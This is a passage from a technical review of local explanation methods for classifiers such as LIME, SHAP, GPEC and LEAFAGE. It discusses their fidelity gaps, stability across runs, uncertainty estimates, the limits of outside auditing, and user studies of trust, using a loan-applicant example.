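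SHAP had no gap, because Shapley values by construction add up to the classifier's output for the instance. This does not guarantee that the individual values are right or that they hold for anyone nearby. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited explanations to fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME.

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022), a study of six explanation methods including LIME and SHAP, also found that explanation quality can differ by race and gender.

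*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) investigates where such gaps come from. The researchers simulated 20,000 people in two groups so that they could change one property of the data at a time. They used LIME without binning.

Group size alone made almost no difference. With a neural network that didn't receive group membership as an input, the fidelity gap was 0.19 points whether the smaller group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. Incomplete coverage of a group's range mattered more. When the training data for one group covered only 20% of the range found in the test data, the fidelity gap rose from 0.18 to 0.84 points, and to 4.46 if the network did receive group membership. For the bank, 50 young applicants with varied incomes might therefore be more useful than 500 who all earn about the same.

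The largest gap, 27.6 points, arose when a feature affected the outcome differently in the two groups and group membership wasn't an input to the network. Including it reduced the gap to 5.9 points. The gap was probably larger without it because the group could nearly be inferred from the other features, so the network could learn both relationships, but only as a sharply bent function that a linear surrogate can't fit. Removing a protected attribute from a classifier may therefore make its explanations less equal between groups.

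Size also had some effect in real data. When Mhasawade and colleagues raised the share of men in the Adult training data from 5% to 50%, the gap for logistic regression fell by one to two points.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) studies explanations for text by comparing pairs of sentences that are identical except for gendered words, such as "he" and "she", so the two groups can't differ in subject matter. The paper examines whether explanations are less faithful, more complex or less robust for one gender, and warns that unfaithful explanations could lead people to rely on incorrect outputs. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe explanation quality as systematically lower for demographic minorities, which is too sweeping given the results for Adult.

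Attempts to close the gaps have had partial success. Balagopalan and colleagues fitted each LIME surrogate twice, the second time giving extra weight to the points it had first misclassified. For neural networks, this narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets, though gaps of one to two points remained in some cases. It did not narrow them on the reoffending data. Reweighting can't add information about parts of a group's range that are missing from the training data.

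### Uncertainty from the decision boundary

An unusual case may get a poor explanation, so a warning would be useful. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP, give a range for each coefficient. The range reflects how well the perturbed points determine the surrogate, so it narrows as points are added. With enough queries, the 19-year-old's explanation would look as certain as a typical case's.

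Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, propose a different measure, GPEC (Gaussian process explanation uncertainty). A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new point from the values at known points, giving more weight to the more similar points. In GPEC, the known values are explanations of training records. The uncertainty is high when an applicant's explanation is hard to predict from the explanations of similar records.

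To see how this works, take a single training record with similarity $k$ to the instance, on a scale where every point has similarity 1 to itself. If its explanation has sampling noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the uncertainty for the instance is

$$V = 1 - \frac{k^2}{1 + \sigma^2}.$$

For a close neighbour with $k = 0.9$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, this gives 0.26, and removing the noise lowers it to 0.19. For a remote neighbour with $k = 0.3$, it gives 0.92 with the noise and 0.91 without, so more sampling hardly helps.

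Ordinary distance could define similarity, but Hill and colleagues also want it to fall where the decision boundary is complicated. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Sample points on the boundary, where the classifier's probability is 0.5.
2. Measure the distance $d_{\text{geo}}(m, m')$ between each pair of boundary points along the boundary itself. On a winding boundary, this is much longer than the straight line between them.
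3. Convert the distance into a similarity, $\exp[-\lambda\, d_{\text{geo}}(m, m')]$.
4. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, average these similarities over all pairs of boundary points, giving $m$ a weight proportional to $\exp(-\rho\lVert x - m\rVert^2)$ and $m'$ a corresponding weight for $x'$.

They prove that bending a piecewise linear boundary lowers the similarity between inputs. In experiments, they made classifiers simpler by penalising large trees and recorded the average uncertainty:

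| Data | Method | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | GPEC | 1.573 | 1.158 |
| Census | BayesLIME | 0.097 | 0.095 |
| Online shoppers | GPEC | 0.209 | 0.092 |
| Online shoppers | BayesLIME | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| German credit | GPEC | 2.665 | 0.250 |
| German credit | BayesLIME | 0.085 | 0.045 |

The scales differ between methods, so only the changes are comparable. GPEC clearly responds to the classifier's complexity, while BayesLIME mostly doesn't. But the test doesn't show that explanations with high GPEC uncertainty are wrong. With enough queries, an explainer could compute an applicant's explanation precisely, and GPEC might still report high uncertainty because nearby explanations are different. A high value is better read as a sign that the explanation has little coverage.

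GPEC also detects sparse regions less reliably than Hill and colleagues expect. They expect uncertainty to rise with distance from the training records, but the weights in step 4 always add up to 1, so only the relative distances to the boundary points matter. If the boundary is a straight line, moving an applicant directly away from it changes neither the weights nor the uncertainty, however far the applicant ends up from any record. The uncertainty from their baseline method, a Gaussian process based on ordinary distance, would rise. But that method ignores the boundary, so someone concerned about both problems could reasonably compute both measures.

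Once trained, GPEC took less than 0.4 seconds to assess 100 explanations on tabular data, compared with 5 to 140 seconds for the Bayesian methods. Training takes longer because finding the boundary requires many queries. The quality of the result also depends on the quality of the sample of boundary points.

### When no further queries are possible

An outside auditor may have only a file of past inputs and the classifier's outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (Ahn, Grana and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to compute intervals for feature importance from such a file. The method finds the $m$ records nearest to the instance and fits a polynomial, usually quadratic, to the classifier's outputs. The polynomial's slope along each feature at the instance measures that feature's importance. The method then refits the polynomial to about 1,000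 random subsets of the neighbourhood, each containing a fraction $c$ of the records, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the slopes for each feature. This is a form of bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the available data.

A simulation with known true slopes compared coverage, or how often each method's intervals contained the true slope, at a given average width. The standard regression formula did as well as the bootstrap up to about 80% coverage. Beyond that, its intervals became much wider for little gain, while the bootstrap kept improving. BayesLIME, adapted to work without new queries, also stalled at about 80% unless its intervals were impractically wide. The true function was far from a polynomial, and both the regression formula and BayesLIME assume that the surrogate has the right form.

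Ahn and colleagues rightly avoid calling their ranges confidence intervals, because the width depends heavily on $c$. They used $c = 0.9$ for two of their three real datasets. At that value, a simple average would vary only a third as much between subsets as between fresh samples of $m$ records, assuming the subsets are drawn without replacement, as the description suggests. The widths can help rank features by uncertainty, but their absolute size means little.

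For an instance in a sparse region, the intervals can be badly misleading. Refitting a straight line to subsets of the 150 debts nearest to 3 would consistently give slopes close to 0.19 rather than the true 0.30, because every subset has the same lopsided distribution. The interval would also be reassuringly narrow, because those 150 debts are spread about four times as widely as the 150 nearest to the average, and for errors of the same size, a wider spread makes a fitted slope proportionally more precise. A quadratic would recover the true slope here because the curve is itself quadratic, but it could easily fail if the probability levelled off above 2.5, where the bank has only about six records.

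Ahn and colleagues recommend choosing a larger $m$ where the data are denser, which implies a smaller one for unusual instances. But a small neighbourhood may contain too few records to fit the surrogate. With four features, a quadratic with all its interaction terms has 15 coefficients, so 40 neighbours might be enough. With the 57 features of Spambase, one of their test datasets, it has 1,711 coefficients. Ahn and colleagues used 150 neighbours for every email, which is too few to determine such a quadratic even where the data are dense.

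## How much do sampling choices change the explanation, and how can that be checked?

Two analysts explaining the same loan refusal can get different results because their random draws or their sampling rules differ. Using more perturbed points reduces the variation from random draws but not the difference between rules, because results from different rules converge to different explanations. Repeated runs with one rule therefore measure only the variation from random draws.

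### Running LIME again

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation*, ran LIME 100 times on a random forest's prediction for one patient from a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features. (Their S-LIME is a different method from Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME.) Each run used 1,000 perturbed points and selected five features. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order changed between runs.

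They also compared the feature lists from 20 runs on one patient using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Features compared | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 |

The top two features were always the same pair, so the 0.61 in the first row means that 15 runs put one of them first and 5 put the other first. The 0.66 for the top four is worse than it looks, because two runs that disagree on the fourth feature still share three of the five features that appear in either list, which gives 0.6. An average of 0.66 therefore means that only about 15% of pairs of runs agreed on the fourth feature.

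Averaged over 50 patients, the index fell from 0.90 for the top feature to 0.80 for the top five. For a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs, it fell from 0.54 to 0.34.

By contrast, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, March 2026) reported almost perfect stability for LIME with a linear surrogate. Stability scores ranged from 0.980 to 0.999 over eight datasets, with 0.997 on the same breast-cancer data. The two results are compatible because the studies differ in several ways.

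The main difference is the measure. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of coefficients. Suppose one run gives income, debt and age coefficients of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.05, and the next gives 0.29, 0.30 and 0.05. The cosine similarity is 0.999, but the leading feature has changed, so the Jaccard index for the top feature is 0. A cosine of 0.997 allows a random error of about 5% on a typical coefficient, which is enough to swap features of similar importance. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on images, uses the rank correlation between runs, which detects such swaps.

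Feature selection also affects how much the explanation varies. Zhou and colleagues selected features with LASSO, which adds them one at a time, and a small random difference can decide which comes next. They showed this with the function $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$, using 1,000 points, independent features and no noise. LASSO picked $x_3$ before $x_2$ in about 20% of runs, whereas ordinary regression would have recovered all three coefficients exactly in every run. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compare complete lists of coefficients, so no feature can drop out.

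Sample size probably explains some of the gap too. The random error of a coefficient shrinks with the square root of the number of points, so it's about 2.2 times as large with 1,000 points as with the LIME library's default of 5,000. The classifiers also differed, as Bouyahia and Kalogeratos explained a neural network and Zhou and colleagues explained a forest. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the forest with a support-vector machine, the index for one patient's top five features was only 0.18.

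S-LIME chooses the number of points automatically. Whenever LASSO is about to add a feature, S-LIME tests whether the best candidate is significantly ahead of the runner-up. If it isn't, S-LIME increases the number of points from $n$ to

$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2,$$

where $z_p$ and $z_\alpha$ are the normal-distribution cut-offs for the current p-value and the required one. With 1,000 points, a p-value of 0.20 and a required value of 0.05, it would ask for about 3,800. Two equally important features can never pass this test, so the method needs an upper limit. With a limit of 10,000 points, the index over the 50 breast-cancer patients rose to 0.98 for the top feature but only 0.84 for the top five.

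Explanations can also be highly stable when the surrogate fits poorly. On images of handwritten digits, linear LIME scored 0.980 for stability but had an $R^2$ of only 0.243. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute such near-perfect stability scores largely to the inflexibility of a linear surrogate.

### How far down the list can one read?

A ranking can be reliable at the top and arbitrary further down. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a way to find where it stops being reliable. They ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 cases per dataset and recorded how much every feature's importance varied. They then measured how far the distributions for two features overlap, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For two bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres $\Delta$ apart, the separation is

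$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. An explanation is $k$-stable if all pairs among its top $k$ features reach a chosen separation.

Suppose the bank's coefficients for debt, income and age have sizes of 0.110, 0.080 and 0.073, each with a random error of 0.007. The separation is 0.98 between debt and income but only 0.55 between income and age, and about a quarter of runs would put age ahead of income. The bank could then safely say that debt mattered most, but not which feature came second. Sampling more points per run would narrow the spread of the coefficients, while more runs would only measure it more precisely.

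For random forests, SHAP's rankings were usually more stable than LIME's. On two of the four datasets, SHAP's values were practically identical in all 50 runs, as one would expect if the background records stay the same between runs.

### Redrawing SHAP's background records

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on the same trained classifier and the same case, each time with 100 newly drawn background records. The table shows how often the most important feature changed for one neural network.

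| Dataset | Cases | Pairs of runs with different top features | Cases where the five runs did not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The Give Me Some Credit dataset has ten features, and KernelSHAP evaluated up to 1,024 subsets of them, the total number possible. The variation in its explanations for this dataset should therefore come only from the background records. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many of the features have small, similar importances, so small changes reorder them.

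The opening example is an applicant to whom the network gave a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. The main reasons were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account and credit history in another. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median German Credit applicant, three features each reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

The straight-line distance between two lists of Shapley values almost never exceeded the reference level that Hwang and colleagues set for random variation. This distance can be small even when the leading feature changes, and cosine similarity has the same limitation.

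Using more background records makes the explanation more stable between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, the set of top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 records and in 19% with 1,600. Replacing the random records with 100 cluster centres made the runs agree much more closely, so a user who looked only at stability would choose the cluster centres. But this replacement also changed the sampling rule. For a decision tree on this dataset, the top three features computed with cluster centres differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random records.

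### When does a change of rule matter?

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested LIME on data for which they knew the right answer. They divided an eight-feature space into six regions by splitting on the first three features. In each region, three features determined the class. They ran LIME 100 times on a point in each region. At one point, where features 5, 6 and 7 determined the class, LIME mostly chose the features used for the splits. When they shrank the sampling width to a tenth, LIME found the three local features, which more reruns at the original width would not have revealed.

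Whether a change affects an explanation can be checked by comparing its effect with the difference between two runs that differ only in their random seed. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, calls this difference the seed-noise floor. Patel explained a random forest's predictions for 120 people in the Adult census data, then replaced their exact ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 age bands, defined in two ways. This changes the classifier's input rather than the sampling rule, but the same check works for both. LIME's coefficient for age moved by more than its noise floor in only two of the six conditions, even with 5,000 points, while KernelSHAP's value for age did so in all six.

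A shift in the explanation can be real even if it is smaller than the difference between two seeds. Patel reused the same random points before and after rounding the ages, so a shift that small could still appear in every run. Someone who saw only one explanation from each condition couldn't tell it from chance. LIME's $R^2$ stayed almost constant while its coefficients changed, so a fidelity score can't replace this comparison.

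### Six samplers, 250 people

Burger compared sampling rules directly. The classifier was a random forest trained on six Adult features: age, weekly hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. For each of 250 people, Burger took the 150 most similar training records and built five neighbourhoods of 1,500 points from them:

- The joint reference resamples whole records.
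- The joint redraw does the same with new random draws.
- The numerical shuffle takes the reference points and shuffles age and hours separately, which breaks their links with the other features.
- The categorical shuffle does this to the other four features.
- The all-feature shuffle does it to all six.

The sixth neighbourhood came from LIME's own sampler with binning off. LIME's weighting and ridge regression stayed the same throughout. Burger tested every surrogate on the 50 most similar real records in a separate part of the data.

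| Sampler | Top feature differs from reference | Squared error on real neighbours | Absolute error at the instance | Points flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reference | – | 0.0064 | 0.043 | 4.2% |
| Joint redraw | 8.0% | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 4.2% |
| Numerical shuffle | 16.4% | 0.0064 | 0.034 | 4.4% |
| Categorical shuffle | 17.6% | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 4.8% |
| All-feature shuffle | 20.4% | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 4.8% |
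| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 35.9% |

Redrawing the samples under the same rule changed the top feature for 8% of people, which gives a baseline for random variation. Shuffling roughly doubled this rate, but some of the increase may also be random, because shuffling is itself random.

The explanations from the first five samplers were almost equally accurate on real neighbours, so fidelity can't be used to choose between them. For one person in five, the all-feature shuffle gave a different main reason with almost no loss of accuracy. This can happen when the classifier isn't linear, because different straight-line fits then capture different aspects of it.

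The shuffles are a mild test of what happens when a sampler ignores the links between features. They raised the share of unusual points only from 4.2% to at most 4.8%, probably because the 150 most similar records already have many values in common. The result is weak evidence about samplers that combine values from the whole population.

LIME's own sampler combines values from the whole population, and its explanations were very different from the reference's. The two methods picked different features 90% of the time. If each had picked one of the six features at random, they would have disagreed 83% of the time, so the higher rate points to a systematic difference. LIME's squared error on real neighbours was 2.7 times that of the reference, and it was higher in all ten random splits of the data.

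This comparison can't show which property of LIME's sampler is responsible, because several change at once. The sampler covers the whole range of the data, centres its numerical values on the average person, draws each feature separately and generates new values such as 37.4 hours a week. The test records also favour the other samplers, which build their points from similar records near the same person. Burger therefore treats the result as a comparison of practical configurations rather than a judgement of LIME.

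Two more samplers would help separate the causes. One would resample whole records from the entire training set, and the other would shuffle each column of those records separately. Comparing the two would show the effect of ignoring links between features at LIME's scale, and comparing the first with the joint reference would show the effect of width.

### Where is the surrogate wrong?

Burger's test on real neighbours suits someone who wants to know about similar people, but a surrogate can do well on average across those neighbours and still be wrong about the person whose prediction it is supposed to explain. In another experiment, Burger trained a neural network on half-moons data and chose 50 instances on its decision boundary. For each instance, Burger fitted a logistic regression to 3,000 points drawn from a normal distribution around it and tested the regression on 4,500 new points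 from the same distribution.

| Distance from the instance | Share of test points | Squared error | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All points | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The error close to the instance was twice the overall error, but it hardly affected the average because so few test points were that close. At the instances themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. The classifier returned 0.62 for our refused applicant, so a surrogate with an error of that size could return 0.43, which would mean granting the loan.

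Burger chose a difficult case, with a curved boundary, instances right on it and a surrogate that gave nearby points no extra weight. The experiment shows that an average can hide a large local error, but not how often this happens in practice.

Splitting the existing test points by distance works with two features but quickly fails with more. With four features, only 0.1% of points from the same bell curve would lie within 0.3 of the instance, which is about four points out of 4,500. It's better to draw separate test points inside the chosen radius, as Laugel and colleagues did. Because the radius affects the result, it makes sense to report results for several radii.

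The last column of the table compares the surrogate with a simpler predictor. Burger defines Target-Model Skill as

$$\mathrm{TMS}_\mu(g; r) = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g, f)}{D_\mu(r, f)},$$

where $D_\mu$ is again the average squared difference on the evaluation distribution $\mu$, and $r$ is a reference predictor. Here $r$ always returns the classifier's average probability over the points used for fitting. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative value means worse. $R^2$ is the special case in which the reference is the classifier's average on the test points.

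Skill is useful because a surrogate can have a small error and still do worse than a constant prediction. Suppose the classifier's probabilities near the applicant are spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.64, and the surrogate has a squared error of 0.002. Always predicting 0.62 would give an error of 0.00013, so the surrogate's skill is about −14, and its coefficients would describe differences that aren't in the classifier's probabilities.

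### Checking the points themselves

Two further checks use only the perturbed points. A constraint check counts the points that break a stated rule. Of the points from LIME's own sampler in the six-feature Adult test, 0.2% broke a physical rule, 4.5% fell outside the dataset's criteria for age and working hours, and 99.9% contained a non-integer value. Only the 0.2% describe impossible people. Because the result depends heavily on the rules, a report should name the ones it used. Burger's tests of noise that preserves correlations show that a constraint check is still needed when points pass a check for unusual combinations.

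An anomaly check counts the points that lie unusually far from real records. Burger set the cut-off so that about 10% of real records would exceed it, so LIME's rate is about three and a half times the rate for real records. Burger also kept the records used for this check separate from those used to build the neighbourhoods, because a resampled record would otherwise match itself at distance zero and be unlikely to count as unusual.

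Both rates normally count every point equally, but a surrogate may give distant points almost no weight. Weighting the flagged points as the surrogate does would show how much they can influence the explanation.

### What can an outside auditor verify?

The fidelity tests above assume that the auditor can query the classifier freely. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study an auditor who can't. For example, a group of loan applicants might pool the decisions and explanations they received to find out whether the bank made the explanations up.

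An auditor can treat each explanation as a region around an applicant, together with a simple rule that should hold inside it, and test that rule on the other applicants who fall in the region. The aim is to estimate how many explanations are wrong for more than a chosen share $\gamma$ of the people in their regions. The difficulty depends on the locality $\lambda$, the smallest share of the population that any region contains.

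Suppose a region contains one applicant in 1,000. The auditor needs to pool about 30,000 decisions to expect 30 from that region. If the region contains one applicant in a million, the auditor needs about 30 million.

One might hope to combine weak evidence from many regions instead. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this can't work in general. For any auditing method, there are a classifier and a set of explanations for which the method gives an inaccurate estimate with a probability of at least one third, if the number of cases is no more than

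$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1 - c_1\epsilon}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error the auditor is willing to tolerate, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small $\epsilon$, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. The proof constructs classifiers for which a handful of cases from a region carries no information at all, so adding up such handfuls doesn't help. They also describe an auditing method that, with high probability, gives an accurate estimate from a number of cases on the order of

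$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Both results depend on $\lambda$ in nearly the same way.

The region where a local explanation applies can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the middle sphere belongs to a different class from the other two. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that applies in a ball is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with ten features and less than one in a billion with twenty.

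Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations. That claim is stronger than their theorems support, because their own method works when regions are large. A rule that covers 20% of applicants is fairly easy to check from pooled decisions. The lower bound also describes the worst case, and a real classifier might be easier to audit. But the auditor must know the region, and LIME gives coefficients without specifying one. Shapley values don't fit the framework, because they define neither a region nor a rule that could be wrong inside it.

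An auditor who can submit invented applicants can estimate a rule's accuracy to within 0.05 with about 600 queries inside a region, however few real people the region contains, according to the Hoeffding bound used for Anchors. But the estimate describes invented applicants, so the auditor also has to check whether they resemble real ones. An explanation that passes the audit can still mislead in other ways, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

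### Matching the check to the worry

| Worry | Check | Compare the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Another run would give other reasons | Repeat with new seeds and compare the top features | The gaps between the features' importances |
| Another sampling rule would give other reasons | Change only the rule | The change after a mere redraw |
| The surrogate is wrong about this applicant | Measure its error at the instance and within a stated radius | The error of a constant prediction |
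| The points include impossible people | Count broken rules | Zero |
| The points are unlike real customers | Measure the anomaly rate | The rate among separate real records |
| The explanation does not apply to similar customers | Test it on real records nearby, or use GPEC to see whether explanations vary among them | The number of real records in the region |
| The bank made the explanation up | Query the classifier inside the stated region | The accuracy the bank claims |

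Constraint and anomaly checks need no queries to the classifier, so it makes sense to run them first. Repeating an explanation takes many queries, such as 25,000 for five LIME runs at the default setting. Fidelity tests need new queries too, but one set of test points around the applicant can be used to compare all the surrogates.

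## What do these explanations tell someone judging whether a model is reliable?

These checks all test the explanation, but most readers want to judge the classifier, and the data points they need depend on what they want to know. A loan officer may want to know whether the classifier is right about this applicant, an auditor whether it relies on sensible features, and a manager whether it will work for applicants unlike those on file.

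### Which points does each judgement need?

Artificial applicants can't show whether a prediction is right, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid a loan. Checking the prediction requires real customers who resemble the applicant and whose outcomes are known. Suppose the bank has records of 150 such customers from before it introduced the classifier. The classifier gives each of them a default probability of about 0.62, but only 30 (20%) defaulted. A surrogate could fit the classifier perfectly here, but the resulting explanation would be for a predicted risk about three times the observed default rate.

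Someone judging whether the classifier uses sensible features needs points that vary the features separately, but only within what is possible. Suppose the classifier ignores debt altogether, except that its probability drops by 0.5 when debt is below zero, which never happens. With binning off, about 12% of LIME's artificial debts are negative, as in the earlier example, because zero is only 1.2 standard deviations (of €10,000 each) below the average. For every extra €10,000 of debt, an unweighted linear surrogate then adds

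$$0.5 \times \varphi(1.2) \approx 0.10$$

to the probability of default, where $\varphi(1.2)$ is the height of the standard bell curve 1.2 standard deviations from its centre. The auditor would conclude that the classifier penalises debt, which is wrong for every possible applicant. The mistake is also hard to notice, because penalising debt seems sensible.

Judging how a classifier will handle unusual cases requires points in sparse regions where future applicants could fall. If the classifier is erratic only for 19-year-olds with high incomes, a surrogate fitted to the refused applicant's 150 nearest records would give age a small, stable coefficient and would probably pass every fidelity test on real neighbours. A manager might wrongly conclude from this explanation that the bank could safely advertise to young high earners. If two nearly identical artificial records of such 19-year-olds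 got outputs of 0.1 and 0.9, at least one output would probably be far off, though the records wouldn't show which outputs are right.

No study appears to have changed only a surrogate's sampling rule and measured how well people then judge the model. Existing user studies vary other things, so they provide only indirect evidence.

### Close or realistic?

The nearest match is an experiment on counterfactuals in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022). The researchers recruited 100 people online to play a game in which they fed aliens a mix of five plants, and a decision tree determined how fast the pack grew. At regular intervals, players saw a similar mix that would have worked better. One group saw the closest such mix, while the other saw only mixes that occurred in the training data. The second group learned less, although the researchers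 had expected its more realistic mixes to help more. A survey found no difference in how the two groups experienced the game.

This is weak evidence against realistic samples. The training data were 10,922 rows sampled from a table that held every combination 100 times. If the sampling was random, about 28% of the combinations appeared in the data, and the rest were missing by chance, not because they were unrealistic. Restricting the advice to the data therefore mostly made it less close. In a bank's data, many combinations are missing because they are unrealistic. For example, a 29-year-old can't follow advice to have 15 years in the same job.

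### LEAFAGE: real records as examples

Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018), in *LEAFAGE*, avoid invented applicants altogether. For the refused applicant, their method would work like this:

1. Find the nearest past applicant whom the classifier approves. This record stands in for the decision boundary.
2. Take the 40 approved and 40 refused records closest to it, which is ten per feature from each class.
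3. Fit a linear surrogate to these 80 records.
4. Use the surrogate's coefficients $w$ to calculate how dissimilar each past applicant $t$ is from the refused applicant $x$:

$$b(t) = \lvert w \cdot t - w \cdot x \rvert \;\times\; \lVert t - x \rVert$$

5. Show the least dissimilar records from both classes, a bar chart of feature importance, or both.

The formula multiplies the difference between the two applicants' surrogate scores by the ordinary distance between the applicants, so anyone with exactly the same score as the refused applicant counts as identical. A 60-year-old with a much higher income and a much higher debt could therefore top the list of similar customers.

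Adhikari and colleagues compared LEAFAGE's fidelity with LIME's. LIME did significantly better in 11 of 18 tests with linear classifiers, and LEAFAGE did better in 5 of 18 tests with non-linear ones.

For the user study, 114 people were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the 86 who passed attention checks were kept. The participants imagined they were buying a house. Each saw forty houses that a classifier had rated as high or low in value, with one of four displays. They rated the display from 1 to 5, then guessed how the classifier would rate another similar house. The last column of the table seems to show the number of correct guesses out of ten.

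| Display | "I understand how it made the prediction" | "It made me more confident" | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.66 | 3.52 | 8.40 |
| Feature importance | 3.92 | 3.68 | 7.20 |
| Examples | 4.07 | 3.98 | 8.83 |
| Examples and importance | 4.13 | 3.98 | 8.56 |

People who saw feature importance felt they understood the classifier better than with no explanation, but they were significantly worse at predicting its output. Examples were the highest-rated single type of display, but the improvement in people's guesses over no explanation was not significant.

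The result may not carry over to LIME, whose coefficients have signs. LEAFAGE measures a feature's importance as the absolute value of the feature's coefficient times its value, so the bar chart doesn't show whether the feature pushes the prediction up or down. Participants complained that they couldn't tell what change would alter the prediction. The task was also easy, because the new house resembled the one they had just seen, and Adhikari and colleagues suspect that this hid some of the benefit of explanations. All the displays came from the same neighbourhood, so the study can't show whether sampling real records helped.

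### Accurate details can mislead

Real examples can also increase trust in a bad model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. The model is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

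Eighty-three people, split into three groups, each judged eight candidates. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and basic facts about the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics, and the third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and the three most similar candidates in the training data. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. It also rated the model as more trustworthy than the first group did. Of the 28 people in the first group, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

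The display showed the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions for them, which hid that the model predicts every Black man will fail. LEAFAGE sorts its examples by the classifier's decisions. Real outcomes help a reader judge whether a prediction is right, and the classifier's decisions help them judge which features it uses, so it would be best to show both and label them clearly. Correll and colleagues added the similar candidates and the charts at the same time, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the similar candidates contributed.

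Greater reliance on a model is poor evidence that an explanation is good. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that people relied on an AI system more when shown counterfactuals with ranges of values than when shown no explanation. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features.

### Choosing between conflicting explanations

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

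In a separate online study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on the COMPAS data. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they said which one they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicts that involved it, but chose a method based on the network's gradients in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition.

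When explanations conflict, choosing the more intuitive one defeats the purpose of checking whether a model uses sensible features, because the reader will discard the explanation that reveals a strange feature. Two samplers for the same method can produce conflicting explanations, just as two methods can.

Fourteen participants said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no solution, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no solution, therefore seems to represent 12 of these 14 people.

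### Does it help to show uncertainty?

In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) tested the ranges that their methods BayesLIME and BayesSHAP put around coefficients. They computed explanations from 100 perturbed points and again from 10,000. BayesLIME's 95% ranges from 100 points contained the coefficients computed from 10,000 between 91% and 97% of the time, depending on the data.

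Both values came from the same sampler, so this test shows only that the ranges cover random variation. In the debt example, sampling more points would just make a reader more certain of the false coefficient of 0.10.

The ranges are more useful for deciding how many points to draw. After $S$ initial points, the number of further points needed is about

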